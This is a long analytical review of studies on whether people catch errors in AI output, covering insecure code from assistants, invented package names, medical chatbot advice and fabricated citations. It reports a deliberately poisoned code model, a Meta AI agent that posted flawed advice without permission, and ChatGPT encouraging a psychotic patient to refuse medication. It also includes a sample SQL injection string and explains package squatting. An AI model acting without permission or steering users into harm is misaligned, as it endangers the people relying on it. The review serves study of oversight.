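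Database queries are a good example. Suppose a school's website looks up a student by the name that somebody types in. The program has to write a query in SQL, the language that most databases use. It can do this by joining the typed name to the rest of the query:

```python
query = "SELECT * FROM students WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
cursor.execute(query)
```

A safer version sends the name to the database separately:

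```python
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM students WHERE name = %s", (name,))
```

If somebody types `Ana`, both versions return Ana's record. If somebody types `x' OR '1'='1`, the first version returns every student's record, because the quotation mark after the x ends the name early and the rest adds a condition that is always true. Programmers call this attack SQL injection. The second version searches for a student whose name is that entire string and finds nobody.

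A programmer who knows the pattern can spot the flaw from the plus signs, so k may be high for her and zero for a colleague who doesn't. Testing the code with the name O'Brien would also reveal a problem, since the apostrophe breaks the first query, but someone has to think to try it.

### Two early experiments

Two user studies from 2023 reached different conclusions about whether AI assistants made code less secure. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2023) gave 47 people, mostly students, up to two hours for a set of short programming tasks. Of these, 33 could use an assistant built on OpenAI's Codex model, and the other 14 worked without it. Everyone could search the web.

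| Task | Secure answers with the assistant | Secure answers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a message (Python) | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message so that others can verify its sender (Python) | 3% | 21% |
| Open files only from one folder (Python) | 12% | 29% |
| Add a student to a database (JavaScript with SQL) | 36% | 50% |
| Format a number with commas (C) | 21% | 14% |

People with the assistant did worse than the other group on four of the five tasks, but on average they were more confident that their answers were secure on all five. In the puzzle experiments, help from a chatbot also raised people's confidence. The assistant gave one participant message-signing code that was missing a line it needed to run. She added the line, wrote tests to see whether the code worked, and submitted it when it passed, but the tests did not reveal that it was insecure.

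The evidence is weaker than the table suggests. On the database task, 36% of people with the assistant wrote a query open to SQL injection. For people without it, the paper's text gives 7% (one person in 14), but its results table implies 21% (three people). The difference between the groups is statistically significant if the figure is 7% (p = 0.041) but not if it is 21% (p is about 0.32). When Perry and colleagues combined the tasks and adjusted for people's backgrounds, the assistant's effect fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.056).

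Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2023), in *Lost at C*, found that an AI assistant had little effect on the security of student programmers' code. They asked 58 students to write a shopping list program in C, a language in which programmers manage the computer's memory themselves. Students with the assistant produced critical security bugs at a rate no more than 10% higher than students without it, and the researchers concluded that the assistant introduced no new security risks.

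| | Perry and colleagues | Sandoval and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People | 47, mostly students | 58 students |
| Model | codex-davinci-002 | code-cushman-001 |
| Tasks | Five short ones in Python, JavaScript and C | One longer one in C |
| Measure | Share of answers that were secure | Rate of critical security bugs |

The choice of task probably explains much of the disagreement. Perry and colleagues found no clear harm on their own C task either. Their participants struggled to get C code from the assistant and never copied its output directly into their answers, so they had little chance to accept its mistakes. The other four tasks required a security decision, such as which cipher to use, that did not affect whether the code appeared to work.

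The models are a less likely explanation, because Perry and colleagues describe the one in the C study as less powerful, which would normally lead to more errors, not fewer. The studies also used different measures. The unassisted group in Perry and colleagues' study had only 14 people, so one person changes that group's result by about seven percentage points.

### Flaws that researchers planted

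Neither experiment controlled which insecure suggestions people saw, so neither shows what share of them people caught. *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (2023) comes closer to measuring this. Researchers trained a model to suggest insecure code and gave it to professional developers without telling them about the flaws. Ten developers used it to generate whole pieces of code from descriptions, and ten others worked without an AI tool.

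| Flaw | Developers who kept the planted flaw | Developers without a tool who made the same mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption key written into the code | 9 of 10 | 4 of 9 |
| Weak method of encryption | 8 of 10 | 1 of 9 |
| Query open to SQL injection | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Command that lets an attacker run programs | 7 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

Of the 40 possible planted flaws, 33 ended up in the final code. The developers avoided the other seven, or 17.5%, although one developer replaced the planted key with another fixed key. This is close to the 20% of wrong answers that people rejected in the first puzzle experiment. The 17.5% is only a rough catch rate, because a developer could avoid a flaw without noticing it by writing that part of the code independently.

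As in the puzzle experiments, people would have made some of these mistakes anyway. Nine in ten developers working without the tool wrote the SQL flaw, but hardly any of them chose the weak encryption method.

Four of the ten developers who generated code worked mainly in cybersecurity. Two of them each kept all four planted flaws, and the other two together kept three of eight. The six non-specialists kept 22 of 24. Expertise may have helped, but four people are too few to say how much.

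A warning about a specific suggestion can also fail. Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers’ Security Behavior*, asked 76 freelance developers to write code for storing passwords. A site should store each password as a hash, a scrambled version that is hard to turn back into the original. The researchers made a ChatGPT-like assistant recommend MD5, an old hashing method so fast that a thief can test huge numbers of guesses.

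Of the developers whom the researchers notified about insecure recommendations, 32% still accepted weak ones. They mistakenly thought the code was secure, and many were confident about it. The warning gave them a reason to doubt the answer, but a developer who believes MD5 is safe can see it in the code and still approve it.

### Newer assistants and professional developers

More recent experiments give less reason to think that assistants make code worse. For *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (2026), Jost, Horstmann and colleagues had 159 developers build part of a web application in Python. A third used the free version of Google's Gemini, a third the paid version and a third no AI. The researchers asked them all to pay attention to security, then checked the 138 working solutions for five kinds of flaw.

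| Share of working solutions with the flaw | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure password storage | 40% | 17% | 20% |
| SQL injection | 21% | 7% | 14% |
| Cross-site scripting (an attacker's code runs in another user's browser) | 79% | 85% | 66% |
| Cross-site request forgery (another site sends requests in the user's name) | 96% | 93% | 96% |
| Missing checks on what users type | 83% | 90% | 78% |

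The overall security scores did not differ significantly between the groups, averaging 1.8 out of 5 without AI, 2.1 with the free version and 2.3 with the paid one. If the lower rates of SQL injection and bad password storage are real, the most likely reason is that Gemini often suggested safe code. That would lower the error rate e in the formula. The scores don't measure c, because a developer who pastes in a safe query without reading it gets the same score as one who examined it closely.

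More experienced programmers wrote more secure code, but security experience made no significant difference. Several developers said they used their experience to check Gemini's output. Another said they trusted the code because they did not know enough about security to tell whether it was insecure.

Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, looked more directly at whether people noticed flaws. They gave 44 professional developers two tasks in Java, one with GitHub Copilot running on GPT-4o and one without AI. One task was to set up a secure connection to a server, and the other was to write a program that gets a user's permission to count her unread Gmail messages. The developers knew the researchers would judge their code on security.

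With Copilot, 20 of 22 developers produced working code for the harder Gmail task, compared with 10 of 22 without it. But none of the solutions to either task was fully secure, with or without Copilot. On the connection task, every developer left out the check that the server's certificate matches its address. Without that check, an attacker can pose as the server.

Afterwards, the developers rated whether they had solved each task securely. They said they had not for 3 of the 44 solutions they wrote with Copilot and 8 of the 44 they wrote alone, a difference that could be due to chance. These numbers are low partly because the standard was strict. A solution missing a single protection counted as insecure, and a neutral rating did not count as recognising a problem. The developers also wrote or chose some of the flawed code themselves. Even so, they had been told to expect a security evaluation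 and rarely recognised that their code would fail it.

Only two developers deliberately brought up security with Copilot. One asked it to review working code and got several recommendations, including one to store login credentials securely, but finished the task without making the changes. In the formula, this looks like a failure of r, because the developer had received a relevant warning. The other asked Copilot to act as a security expert and got code that accepted any certificate. When the developer told it to double-check, Copilot corrected that flaw.

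Mousavi and colleagues tried a similar request on the 38 conversations they still had. Copilot fixed 13 of the 14 cases in which a program could use an outdated form of encryption, but only 42% of the missing address checks. On the Gmail task, it did not mention several of the flaws. Asking the assistant to review its own code takes little effort, but the value of d for this check varies widely from one flaw to the next.

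Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, watched 14 professional engineers work with Gemini 2.5 Pro on tasks that did not mention security. Two found security problems that nobody had pointed out. One read the code for updating a user's profile and saw at once that it trusted the user ID in the request, so anyone could edit anyone else's profile. The other asked Gemini whether any security concerns remained, and learned that the system could be overloaded in a way he had not considered.

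The other 12 either did not review the code for security or were satisfied with code that contained flaws. All 14 had just been interviewed about security, which should have put it on their minds. But the sessions were short and the code was never going to be used. One engineer who was happy with the result said he would not have accepted it in his job.

Programmers may also miss flaws because they are concentrating on making the program work. Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026), in *The AI tool can't make it any worse*, asked 80 freelance developers to write code that registers new users. They told some to store passwords securely, some to use an AI tool, some to do both and some to do neither.

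Among developers told only to use AI, 15 did, and 12 of them submitted code that stored passwords in plain text. Among those told to do both, 13 used AI, and none of them stored passwords in plain text, although four chose weak hashing. The instruction could have worked by changing what developers asked the AI for, how they read its answer, or both.

Plain text was also common among developers who received neither instruction, most of whom did not use AI, so the AI was not the main cause. When the researchers asked the 41 developers who had submitted plain text to make their code secure, 35 sent a new version, 33 of which used a hash.

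Unlike the early studies, these experiments distinguish whether assistants make programs less secure from whether programmers catch the assistants' errors. Current assistants may not make the average program less secure, because programmers without them make many of the same mistakes. But this isn't evidence that people catch these errors, and programmers noticed little when researchers checked. The models tested are no longer the newest, so some of the flaws may be rarer now.

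### What acceptance rates show

People discussing insecure AI code sometimes confuse three rates: how often models produce insecure code, how often developers accept it, and how often it reaches released software.

The best-known figure for how often language models write insecure code comes from Pearce and colleagues, who found vulnerabilities in about 40% of 1,689 programs generated by GitHub Copilot, according to Jost and colleagues. A later test, summarised by Mousavi and colleagues, found that about 70% of ChatGPT's answers to 48 Java tasks misused security tools. Neither test had developers decide whether to use the code. Both used tasks in which security mistakes were likely, so the rates for everyday code should be lower.

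Developers reject many of the suggestions AI assistants make. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), the research organisation METR studied 16 programmers working on projects they knew well. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they read every line of AI code. The developers in Jost and colleagues' experiment estimated that they had adopted about 57% of Gemini's suggestions. In the older experiment by Perry and colleagues, people without security experience copied 25% of the assistant's outputs on the SQL task and 22% on the encryption task, while those with it copied 7% and 9%.

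That is much more filtering than the puzzle experiments found, and some of it must remove errors. Editing matters too, since Perry and colleagues found that 87% of secure answers differed substantially from anything the assistant had written. But developers also reject correct suggestions because the code is in the wrong style, solves a different problem or arrives after they have thought of something better. The overall acceptance rate therefore can't show how many errors they caught, as an invented example of 1,000 suggestions illustrates.

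| | Insecure suggestions accepted | Secure suggestions accepted | Overall acceptance | Share of accepted code that is insecure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer who can't tell them apart | 120 of 300 | 280 of 700 | 40% | 30% |
| Developer who partly can | 60 of 300 | 340 of 700 | 40% | 15% |

Both developers reject 600 suggestions, but the second accepts half as many flaws.

Mousavi and colleagues describe a study in which Fu and colleagues examined code that developers had generated with Copilot and two other assistants and shared in public GitHub projects. About 30% of the snippets had security weaknesses. Comparing this with the 40% for Copilot's raw output doesn't show how many flaws developers caught, because researchers chose the tasks behind the 40% figure for their security risk, whereas the GitHub code came from whatever people happened to be building.

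Some code on GitHub also belongs to abandoned experiments that are never released, and code reviewers or automated scanners may find flaws in other code before release. Public databases list vulnerabilities in released software, but entries normally don't record whether a person or a model wrote the flawed code. Investigators can sometimes find out from a project's history, since some assistants sign the changes they make. Code that somebody pasted from a chat window has no signature, so a count of vulnerabilities traced to models will be too low. Like a count of invented citations, it also leaves out the errors that people caught.

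### Packages that do not exist

Assistants often recommend software packages by name, and sometimes they invent one that doesn't exist, which is the closest thing in programming to an invented court case. A package is ready-made code that programmers download from a public registry, such as PyPI for Python, instead of writing everything themselves.

When a model invents a package name, the error is easy to catch at first, because the registry has no such package and the installation fails. The programmer doesn't need to be suspicious or know anything about the subject. But anybody can register an unused name. If an attacker notices that models keep inventing a particular one and publishes malicious code under it, the installation succeeds and the package appears to be genuine.

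In *We Have a Package for You!* (2025), Spracklen and colleagues measured how often models name software packages that don't exist. They had 16 models generate 576,000 pieces of code and looked up the packages named in them. On average, the share that did not exist was at least 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for openly available models. The models invented more than 205,000 different names. When the researchers repeated a set of prompts ten times, 43% of the invented names came back every time, so an attacker could predict which names to register.

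Those error rates, mostly for older models, don't show how many programmers tried to install the invented packages. Bar Lanyado, a security researcher, tested this in 2024 by registering an empty package called `huggingface-cli`, a name that models had repeatedly invented. People and automated systems downloaded it more than 30,000 times in three months, and Lanyado found the command to install it in the public instructions for a research project by the Chinese company Alibaba.

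The downloads show that some readers didn't notice the name was invented, but the total of 30,000 can't be used to count them. One company's servers can download a package many times, and some people may have copied the command from a website without seeing a chatbot's answer. It is also unknown how many people looked up the package, saw that it was empty and didn't install it.

### Faulty advice at Meta

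Some technical errors cause harm when a person follows an assistant's advice rather than using its code. According to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, citing The Information, an engineer at Meta asked a technical question on an internal forum. A colleague used an AI agent to analyse the question, and the agent posted a reply without permission. An employee acted on its flawed advice, which gave engineers unauthorised access to sensitive company and user data.

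Meta confirmed the incident and gave it its second-highest internal severity rating. The details are less certain. ITPro reports that the exposure lasted more than two hours, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1471* puts it at nearly two hours and describes the episode as alleged. In both accounts, the data became accessible only after a person read the agent's unauthorised reply and followed its advice.

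## Patients and clinicians who followed wrong medical advice

Someone deciding whether a headache needs an ambulance can't check a chatbot's answer by running it, as with code, or by looking it up, as with a court case. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested what people do with such answers in a trial with 1,298 UK adults, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Each participant read one or two of ten invented scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. They chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

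Three groups each had a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group could use whatever they normally would at home. Most used a search engine or a website they trusted, most often the National Health Service's. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, working alone | Relevant condition came up in chats with people | Chose the right course of action, working alone |
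|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

On average, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using them named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right course of action about as often, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, which implies a rate of up to about 48%. The models also did well on medical exam questions, but tests without human readers measure only a chatbot's errors, not whether people catch them.

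### Symptoms left out, wrong suggestions kept, right ones dropped

Some accuracy was lost before the chatbot gave any advice. A relevant condition came up in about 69% of the chats, compared with 94.9% when the models received the full scenario. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the person's first message left out information needed to identify the condition, and the person mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those.

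The models caused part of this loss. In two of the 30 conversations, the model focused on a single term that was not central to the scenario, such as "Saudi Arabia". Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

People also kept wrong suggestions. The average chat contained 2.21 possible conditions, of which 34.0% were correct. The average participant then listed 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct. One participant explained their choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident".

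The third failure was dropping a correct suggestion. In at least 34 of every 100 cases, a relevant condition came up in the chat but was missing from the person's answer. That is about half of the chats in which one came up. Participants were asked for all the conditions they considered relevant and were not penalised for wrong ones, so someone who copied down every condition in the chat would have scored about 69%, twice what people managed. Such a list would be little use to a real patient, but the difference in scores shows that people were choosing among the suggestions and often chose badly.

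Rough arithmetic suggests that people could barely distinguish correct suggestions from wrong ones. The average chat contained about 0.75 correct conditions and 1.46 wrong ones, and the average final list contained about 0.51 correct and 0.82 wrong. If everything on the lists came from the chats, people kept 68% of the correct suggestions and 56% of the wrong ones. Bean and colleagues also give the average number of relevant conditions that each group named, which comes to about 0.44. With that figure, people kept 59% of the correct suggestions and 61% of the wrong ones.

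None of these figures measures how often people caught wrong advice. A person could give a wrong final answer after following a wrong suggestion, rejecting a right one or never receiving a right one, and all three are scored the same. Someone who dropped a wrong condition may have noticed the mistake or just wanted a short list. Bean and colleagues do not report how often the chatbot recommended the wrong course of action in the conversations, so the share of those errors that people caught cannot be calculated.

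The trial shows that rejecting correct advice can harm patients as much as missing an error. If people had described the whole scenario and followed the model's recommendation, they would have chosen the right course of action about 56% of the time instead of 43%.

In at least one conversation, the user steered the chatbot away from its mistakes. Another user seems to have deliberately held back some information and later used it to test the conditions the chatbot suggested. This worked as a check without another source because the suggestion had to fit a fact the chatbot had not been given. Bean and colleagues do not say how common such successes were.

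The participants were not ill, and each earned £2.25. A patient in pain might describe her symptoms more fully, or might be too frightened to weigh the options. The models date from 2024, and Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to score higher on medical tests but are unsure whether people using them would do better. A model that prompted patients for the missing symptoms, as doctors do, would address the first of the three failures.

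### Lay readers judging finished answers

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues gave people finished answers to judge, so participants didn't have to describe symptoms. The researchers took 150 questions that patients had posted on HealthTap, a website where doctors reply, and had GPT-3, an older model, answer them too. Four doctors rated GPT-3's answers, and the researchers classed 56% as high accuracy and 44% as low accuracy.

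In one experiment, 96 people each read ten questions with an answer from a doctor or GPT-3. They did not know who had written the answers, and they imagined they were the patient.

| Answer | Judged valid | Trustworthiness, out of 5 | Willingness to follow the advice, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| GPT-3, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |

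Readers judged 13% of the low-accuracy answers invalid, compared with 5% of the high-accuracy ones. That gives a d′ of about 0.5, close to the 0.62 in Shaw and Nave's first puzzle experiment. Readers were about as willing to follow the less accurate answers as the others, and the differences could be due to chance (p = 0.094).

Readers judged the doctors' answers most harshly, perhaps because of how they were written. They rated their understanding of the doctors' answers at 3.97 out of 5, compared with about 4.5 for GPT-3's. One doctor's advice on taping an athlete's fingers was full of typing errors, while GPT-3's was neat and easy to read.

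An inaccurate answer could also be too vague for someone without medical training to recognize as wrong. One patient asked whether surgery to reduce the size of the lungs would fix air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no and explained that the usual treatment is to drain the air from around a collapsed lung. GPT-3's answer was that the surgery might help but was not guaranteed to.

However, some of the low-accuracy answers that lay readers accepted may not have been wrong. The doctors rated each answer "yes", "maybe" or "no" for accuracy, and an answer with one "yes" and three "maybes" counted as low. They also knew that GPT-3 had written the answers, which seems to have made them harsher. Six other doctors who rated the answers without knowing the source found no significant difference in accuracy between GPT-3's answers and the HealthTap doctors'.

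A third experiment gives some evidence that readers noticed differences in quality. Telling people that a doctor had written the answers raised their trust in GPT-3's accurate answers but had no significant effect on their trust in its less accurate ones. In these experiments, people said what they would do about somebody else's problem and could use only the text to decide. People in Kim and colleagues' experiment on hedged medical answers could look things up.

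### Doctors who received wrong advice

Doctors know far more about medicine than the people in these experiments, so they should recognise more errors unaided (higher k). In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) planned a trial to measure how far doctors defer to faulty advice from ChatGPT. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* gives the results. The participants were 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations or ignore them. For half of the doctors, the researchers put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

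| | Error-free recommendations | Errors in three of the six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After statistical adjustment, the gaps were 14.0 and 18.3 percentage points. Both averages include the three cases without errors, so the effect on the flawed cases was probably about twice as large. If the two groups did equally well on the cases without errors, the doctors who received errors correctly diagnosed between 54% and 62% of the flawed cases, depending on whether the calculation uses the adjusted gap.

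NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of the doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT, so some of those assigned flawed recommendations never saw the errors. If the doctors who didn't consult it did as well as the group with error-free recommendations, those who did were right in roughly 40% to 50% of the flawed cases. To be right, they must have rejected the wrong diagnosis, whereas people in the first puzzle experiment rejected only 20% of wrong answers. The tasks were very different, and the estimate depends on several assumptions, including that every error affected the main diagnosis. Still, it suggests that the doctors caught a substantial share of the errors and missed many others.

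The researchers attribute the lower scores to automation bias, but the trial had no group working without ChatGPT. The comparison group received correct recommendations, which may have raised its scores. A doctor who spotted all three errors and then worked alone could still have scored lower than a doctor who had three more correct recommendations. Part of the gap may therefore come from lacking good advice rather than following bad advice.

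The trial also doesn't show whether more experienced doctors caught more errors. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the clearest evidence on that, a study of breast X-rays by Dratsch and colleagues that did not involve a language model. Twenty-seven radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, using a standard scale. For each mammogram, they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

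| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Lowest possible d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 0.0 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 0.2 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 0.8 |

The d′ values are minimums because a radiologist could reject a wrong suggestion and still choose another wrong rating. All three groups rejected nearly a fifth of the right suggestions, so the most experienced radiologists were better at recognizing wrong suggestions, not just more suspicious of the machine. Even so, they gave the wrong rating for more than half of the mammograms with a wrong suggestion. The researchers did not test the radiologists without suggestions, so some of those mistakes may have had nothing to do with the advice.

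### Doctors who ignored good advice

Doctors, like Bean and colleagues' participants, sometimes get little benefit from a model that performs well on its own. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 generalists and emergency doctors, some of whom could use a language model. Those with the model had a median reasoning score of 76%, compared with 74% for those using only conventional resources, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors who used it may have rejected its correct suggestions or given it too little information, as many lay users did. A later trial found that GPT-4 modestly improved doctors' performance on patient care tasks, according to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*.

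If doctors make both kinds of mistake, they need help deciding which recommendations to doubt. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial of such help with 72 doctors trained in using AI. The trial used a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1. All the doctors received recommendations with serious errors in three of six cases. Half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, along with a numerical accuracy rating and a traffic-light color for each recommendation. The ratings came from three other language models.

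The doctors who saw these cues scored significantly higher. Like the red marks in the car-buying experiment, each cue applied to a particular answer instead of warning about everything. The overall score does not show whether the cues helped doctors reject errors, trust correct recommendations or both. The cues would fail on any mistake that the three other models shared with ChatGPT.

There is some evidence that doctors in everyday practice do not simply copy what a model writes. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in clinics where some doctors had assessments from a chatbot called PreA. The researchers tried to tell from the doctors' notes which doctors had used it, and did little better than chance. They call this "compelling evidence" that doctors did not adopt the chatbot's content directly.

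That conclusion may be too strong. The notes would also look alike if the chatbot usually wrote what the doctors would have written anyway, or if the doctors ignored its output instead of reading it critically. The result makes it unlikely that doctors copied unusual assessments wholesale, but it does not show how many errors they received or caught.

Doctors also edit the replies that language models draft to patients' messages. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of such drafts. In real-world pilots, clinicians seldom used the drafts, and nearly all of them needed editing before sending. At least some clinicians were evidently reading the drafts, but many of their edits may have removed padding rather than medical errors, because the drafts were generally longer than clinicians' own replies.

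### Three patients

The published case reports show more of what led to a bad decision than the trials do. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He soon began to hallucinate and tried to leave the hospital. Tests suggested bromism, or poisoning by bromide salts, which was common in the early 20th century. His bromide level was more than 200 times the upper limit of normal.

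As he recovered, the man explained that he had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and wanted to remove chloride from his diet. He had studied nutrition in college and treated this as a personal experiment. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months. He spent three weeks in hospital, and his psychotic symptoms improved.

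The man's doctors never had access to his conversation with ChatGPT, and nobody has published it. He said he had read in ChatGPT's answer that bromide can replace chloride, and his doctors thought the answer was probably about other uses, such as cleaning. When they asked an older version, ChatGPT 3.5, what could replace chloride, the response included bromide and a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning. Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* reports as fact that the chatbot suggested the swap, which the evidence doesn't establish.

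Because the conversation is missing, it is unclear whether ChatGPT made the error or the man did. ChatGPT may have told him to eat sodium bromide, which would have been dangerous advice. Or it may have told him, perhaps correctly, that bromide can replace chloride in a cleaning product, and he wrongly applied that to his diet. His studies may have made him more willing to experiment without teaching him enough to see the danger.

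A doctor or pharmacist could have stopped him at any time in those three months, but the case report doesn't mention him consulting anyone before he fell ill. At the hospital, he did not at first say that he was taking any supplements. OpenAI responded to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT* by pointing to its terms of use, which say that users should not rely on its output as their only source of information.

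A second case has a surviving chat log. *Delayed diagnosis of a transient ischemic attack caused by ChatGPT* (Saenger, Hunger and colleagues, 2024) describes a 63-year-old man who began seeing double after a catheter procedure for an irregular heartbeat. The doctor who performed it told him this was a harmless after-effect, but that he should see a general practitioner or go to an emergency department if it happened again.

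The man had another episode. He already suspected a stroke, but he hoped to get a milder explanation from ChatGPT and avoid the trip. He asked, "Is it possible to have visual disturbance after catheter ablation?" ChatGPT 3.5 replied that it was possible and usually temporary, and that he should tell his doctor. He stayed at home. About 24 hours later he had a third episode and called an ambulance. The hospital diagnosed a transient ischaemic attack, a temporary interruption of blood flow to the brain that can precede a stroke. He left two days later with no lasting symptoms.

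In the catch-rate formula's terms, this man had the doubt that most users lack, but his check failed because he asked in a way that invited reassurance and did not mention stroke. When Saenger and colleagues asked whether the visual disturbances could be a stroke, ChatGPT replied that they could and advised against delaying care. The original answer was more incomplete than false, and he did not follow its good advice to contact his doctor.

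The doctor had already given the man the same false reassurance as ChatGPT, though the paper's title attributes the delay to ChatGPT. The doctor had also told him what to do if the symptoms returned. The man found the doctor's explanation partly incomprehensible and ChatGPT's "valuable, precise and understandable". Shekar and colleagues' readers similarly preferred GPT-3's prose. Without the chatbot, the man might have gone to hospital a day earlier or relied on what the doctor had said.

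Other people did intervene in the third case. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his 30s who became manic after taking psilocybin mushrooms, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. He had long conversations with ChatGPT, believed he was having a spiritual awakening, and slept about five hours over six nights. His partner and a friend went with him to an emergency department, where doctors prescribed olanzapine, an antipsychotic drug. He refused it and said a chatbot's advice had influenced him.

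He gave his doctors a transcript, which confirms that ChatGPT discouraged him from taking the drug. ChatGPT also told him, "You're not crazy", and played down the possibility that he was manic, even after he had reached the hospital. Some of its advice was sensible, such as getting enough sleep and not leaving his job without a plan. He didn't ask for such a supportive tone in the transcript, though he may have done so in another chat.

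The doctors detained him under mental health law and restricted his access to chatbots. He agreed to take olanzapine on admission, and his symptoms eased over the following weeks. Shah and Morrin think the drugs were the more likely cause of the episode and describe any contribution from the chatbot as speculative. There is better evidence that the chatbot affected his refusal of treatment, because its advice is in the transcript and he cited it at the time. During a later voluntary hospital stay, he refused olanzapine again. Doctors judged him capable of making that decision, and he continued to improve without it.

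This man could hardly have caught the chatbot's errors himself. He wrote afterwards that he had believed he was thinking more clearly than ever and had begun to ignore advice from his family, friends and doctors. He also put the same prompt into a different language model, whose response suggested speaking to a doctor or another health professional. Comparing the two models might have raised a doubt earlier, if he had been well enough to act on it.

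### People who asked and people who acted

Many people ask chatbots about their health. *Public attitudes and practices toward using AI chatbots for healthcare assistance* reports that 58.2% of survey participants in several countries had used them to identify early symptoms of disease and 53.1% for online health consultations. Bean and colleagues cite a poll in which one in six US adults consulted chatbots for health information at least once a month.

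These counts include everyone who asked a chatbot, whether or not they followed the answer without seeing a clinician. Even a count of only those who did would include people who correctly stayed at home with a cold. To estimate how many people followed wrong advice, researchers would need to know what the chatbot said, what each person did next and what was wrong with them.

Hospitals can supply the diagnosis only for people who come in, and staff may not learn that a chatbot was involved unless they ask.

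## Invented references in research papers, reports and newspapers

Unlike private chats about symptoms, published research papers have references that anyone can look up, and software can check a whole collection. Researchers can therefore estimate the share of papers that were published with an invented reference, including papers that nobody complained about.

The author who gets a reference from a chatbot is its first reader. Editors and peer reviewers, the researchers who assess a paper before publication, read it later. If an invented reference is published, all of them failed to catch it.

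### Accepted papers at AI conferences

In *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, Shmatko, Adam and colleagues list 100 confirmed invented citations in 53 of the 4,841 papers they scanned, or 1.1% (they also give the number of papers as 51). NeurIPS is a leading AI conference, and GPTZero is a Canadian company that sells the software used for the scan. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had found hundreds of invented citations. The software flagged references that it could not find online, and staff then checked them. GPTZero claims that the software catches 99 out of 100 flawed citations. It says that false alarms are more common than misses but doesn't say how common they are.

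Two of the fake references listed their author as "Firstname Lastname and Others", one credited John Doe and Jane Smith, and three had identification numbers ending in "XXXX". Anyone who read those entries would probably have noticed they were fake (k close to 1), so each paper's authors and its three or more reviewers had probably not read them.

Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) estimate in *Phantom References* that about one in twenty NeurIPS papers that year had at least two likely invented references, which is much higher than GPTZero's figure of 1.1%. GPTZero's figure is best treated as a minimum, because the company claims to have found hundreds of fakes but lists only 100.

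Two university teams ran similar audits, using software to compare cited titles with databases and then checking the flagged items by hand. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) covered eight AI and computer security venues from 2020 to 2025. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) covered three language processing conferences in 2024 and 2025.

| Audit | Papers examined | Papers with an invented reference | Flagged items not confirmed |
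|---|---|---|---|
| Shmatko and colleagues | 4,841 | 53 (1.1%) | Not given |
| Xu and colleagues | 56,381 | 604 (1.1%) | 1,791 of 2,530 references (71%) |
| Sakai and colleagues | 17,842 | 295 (1.7%) | 2,655 of 2,950 papers (90%) |

Most of what the software flagged was not confirmed as fake, so an audit without human checking could have overstated the problem several times over. The checking took a team of 16 about a month in Xu and colleagues' audit.

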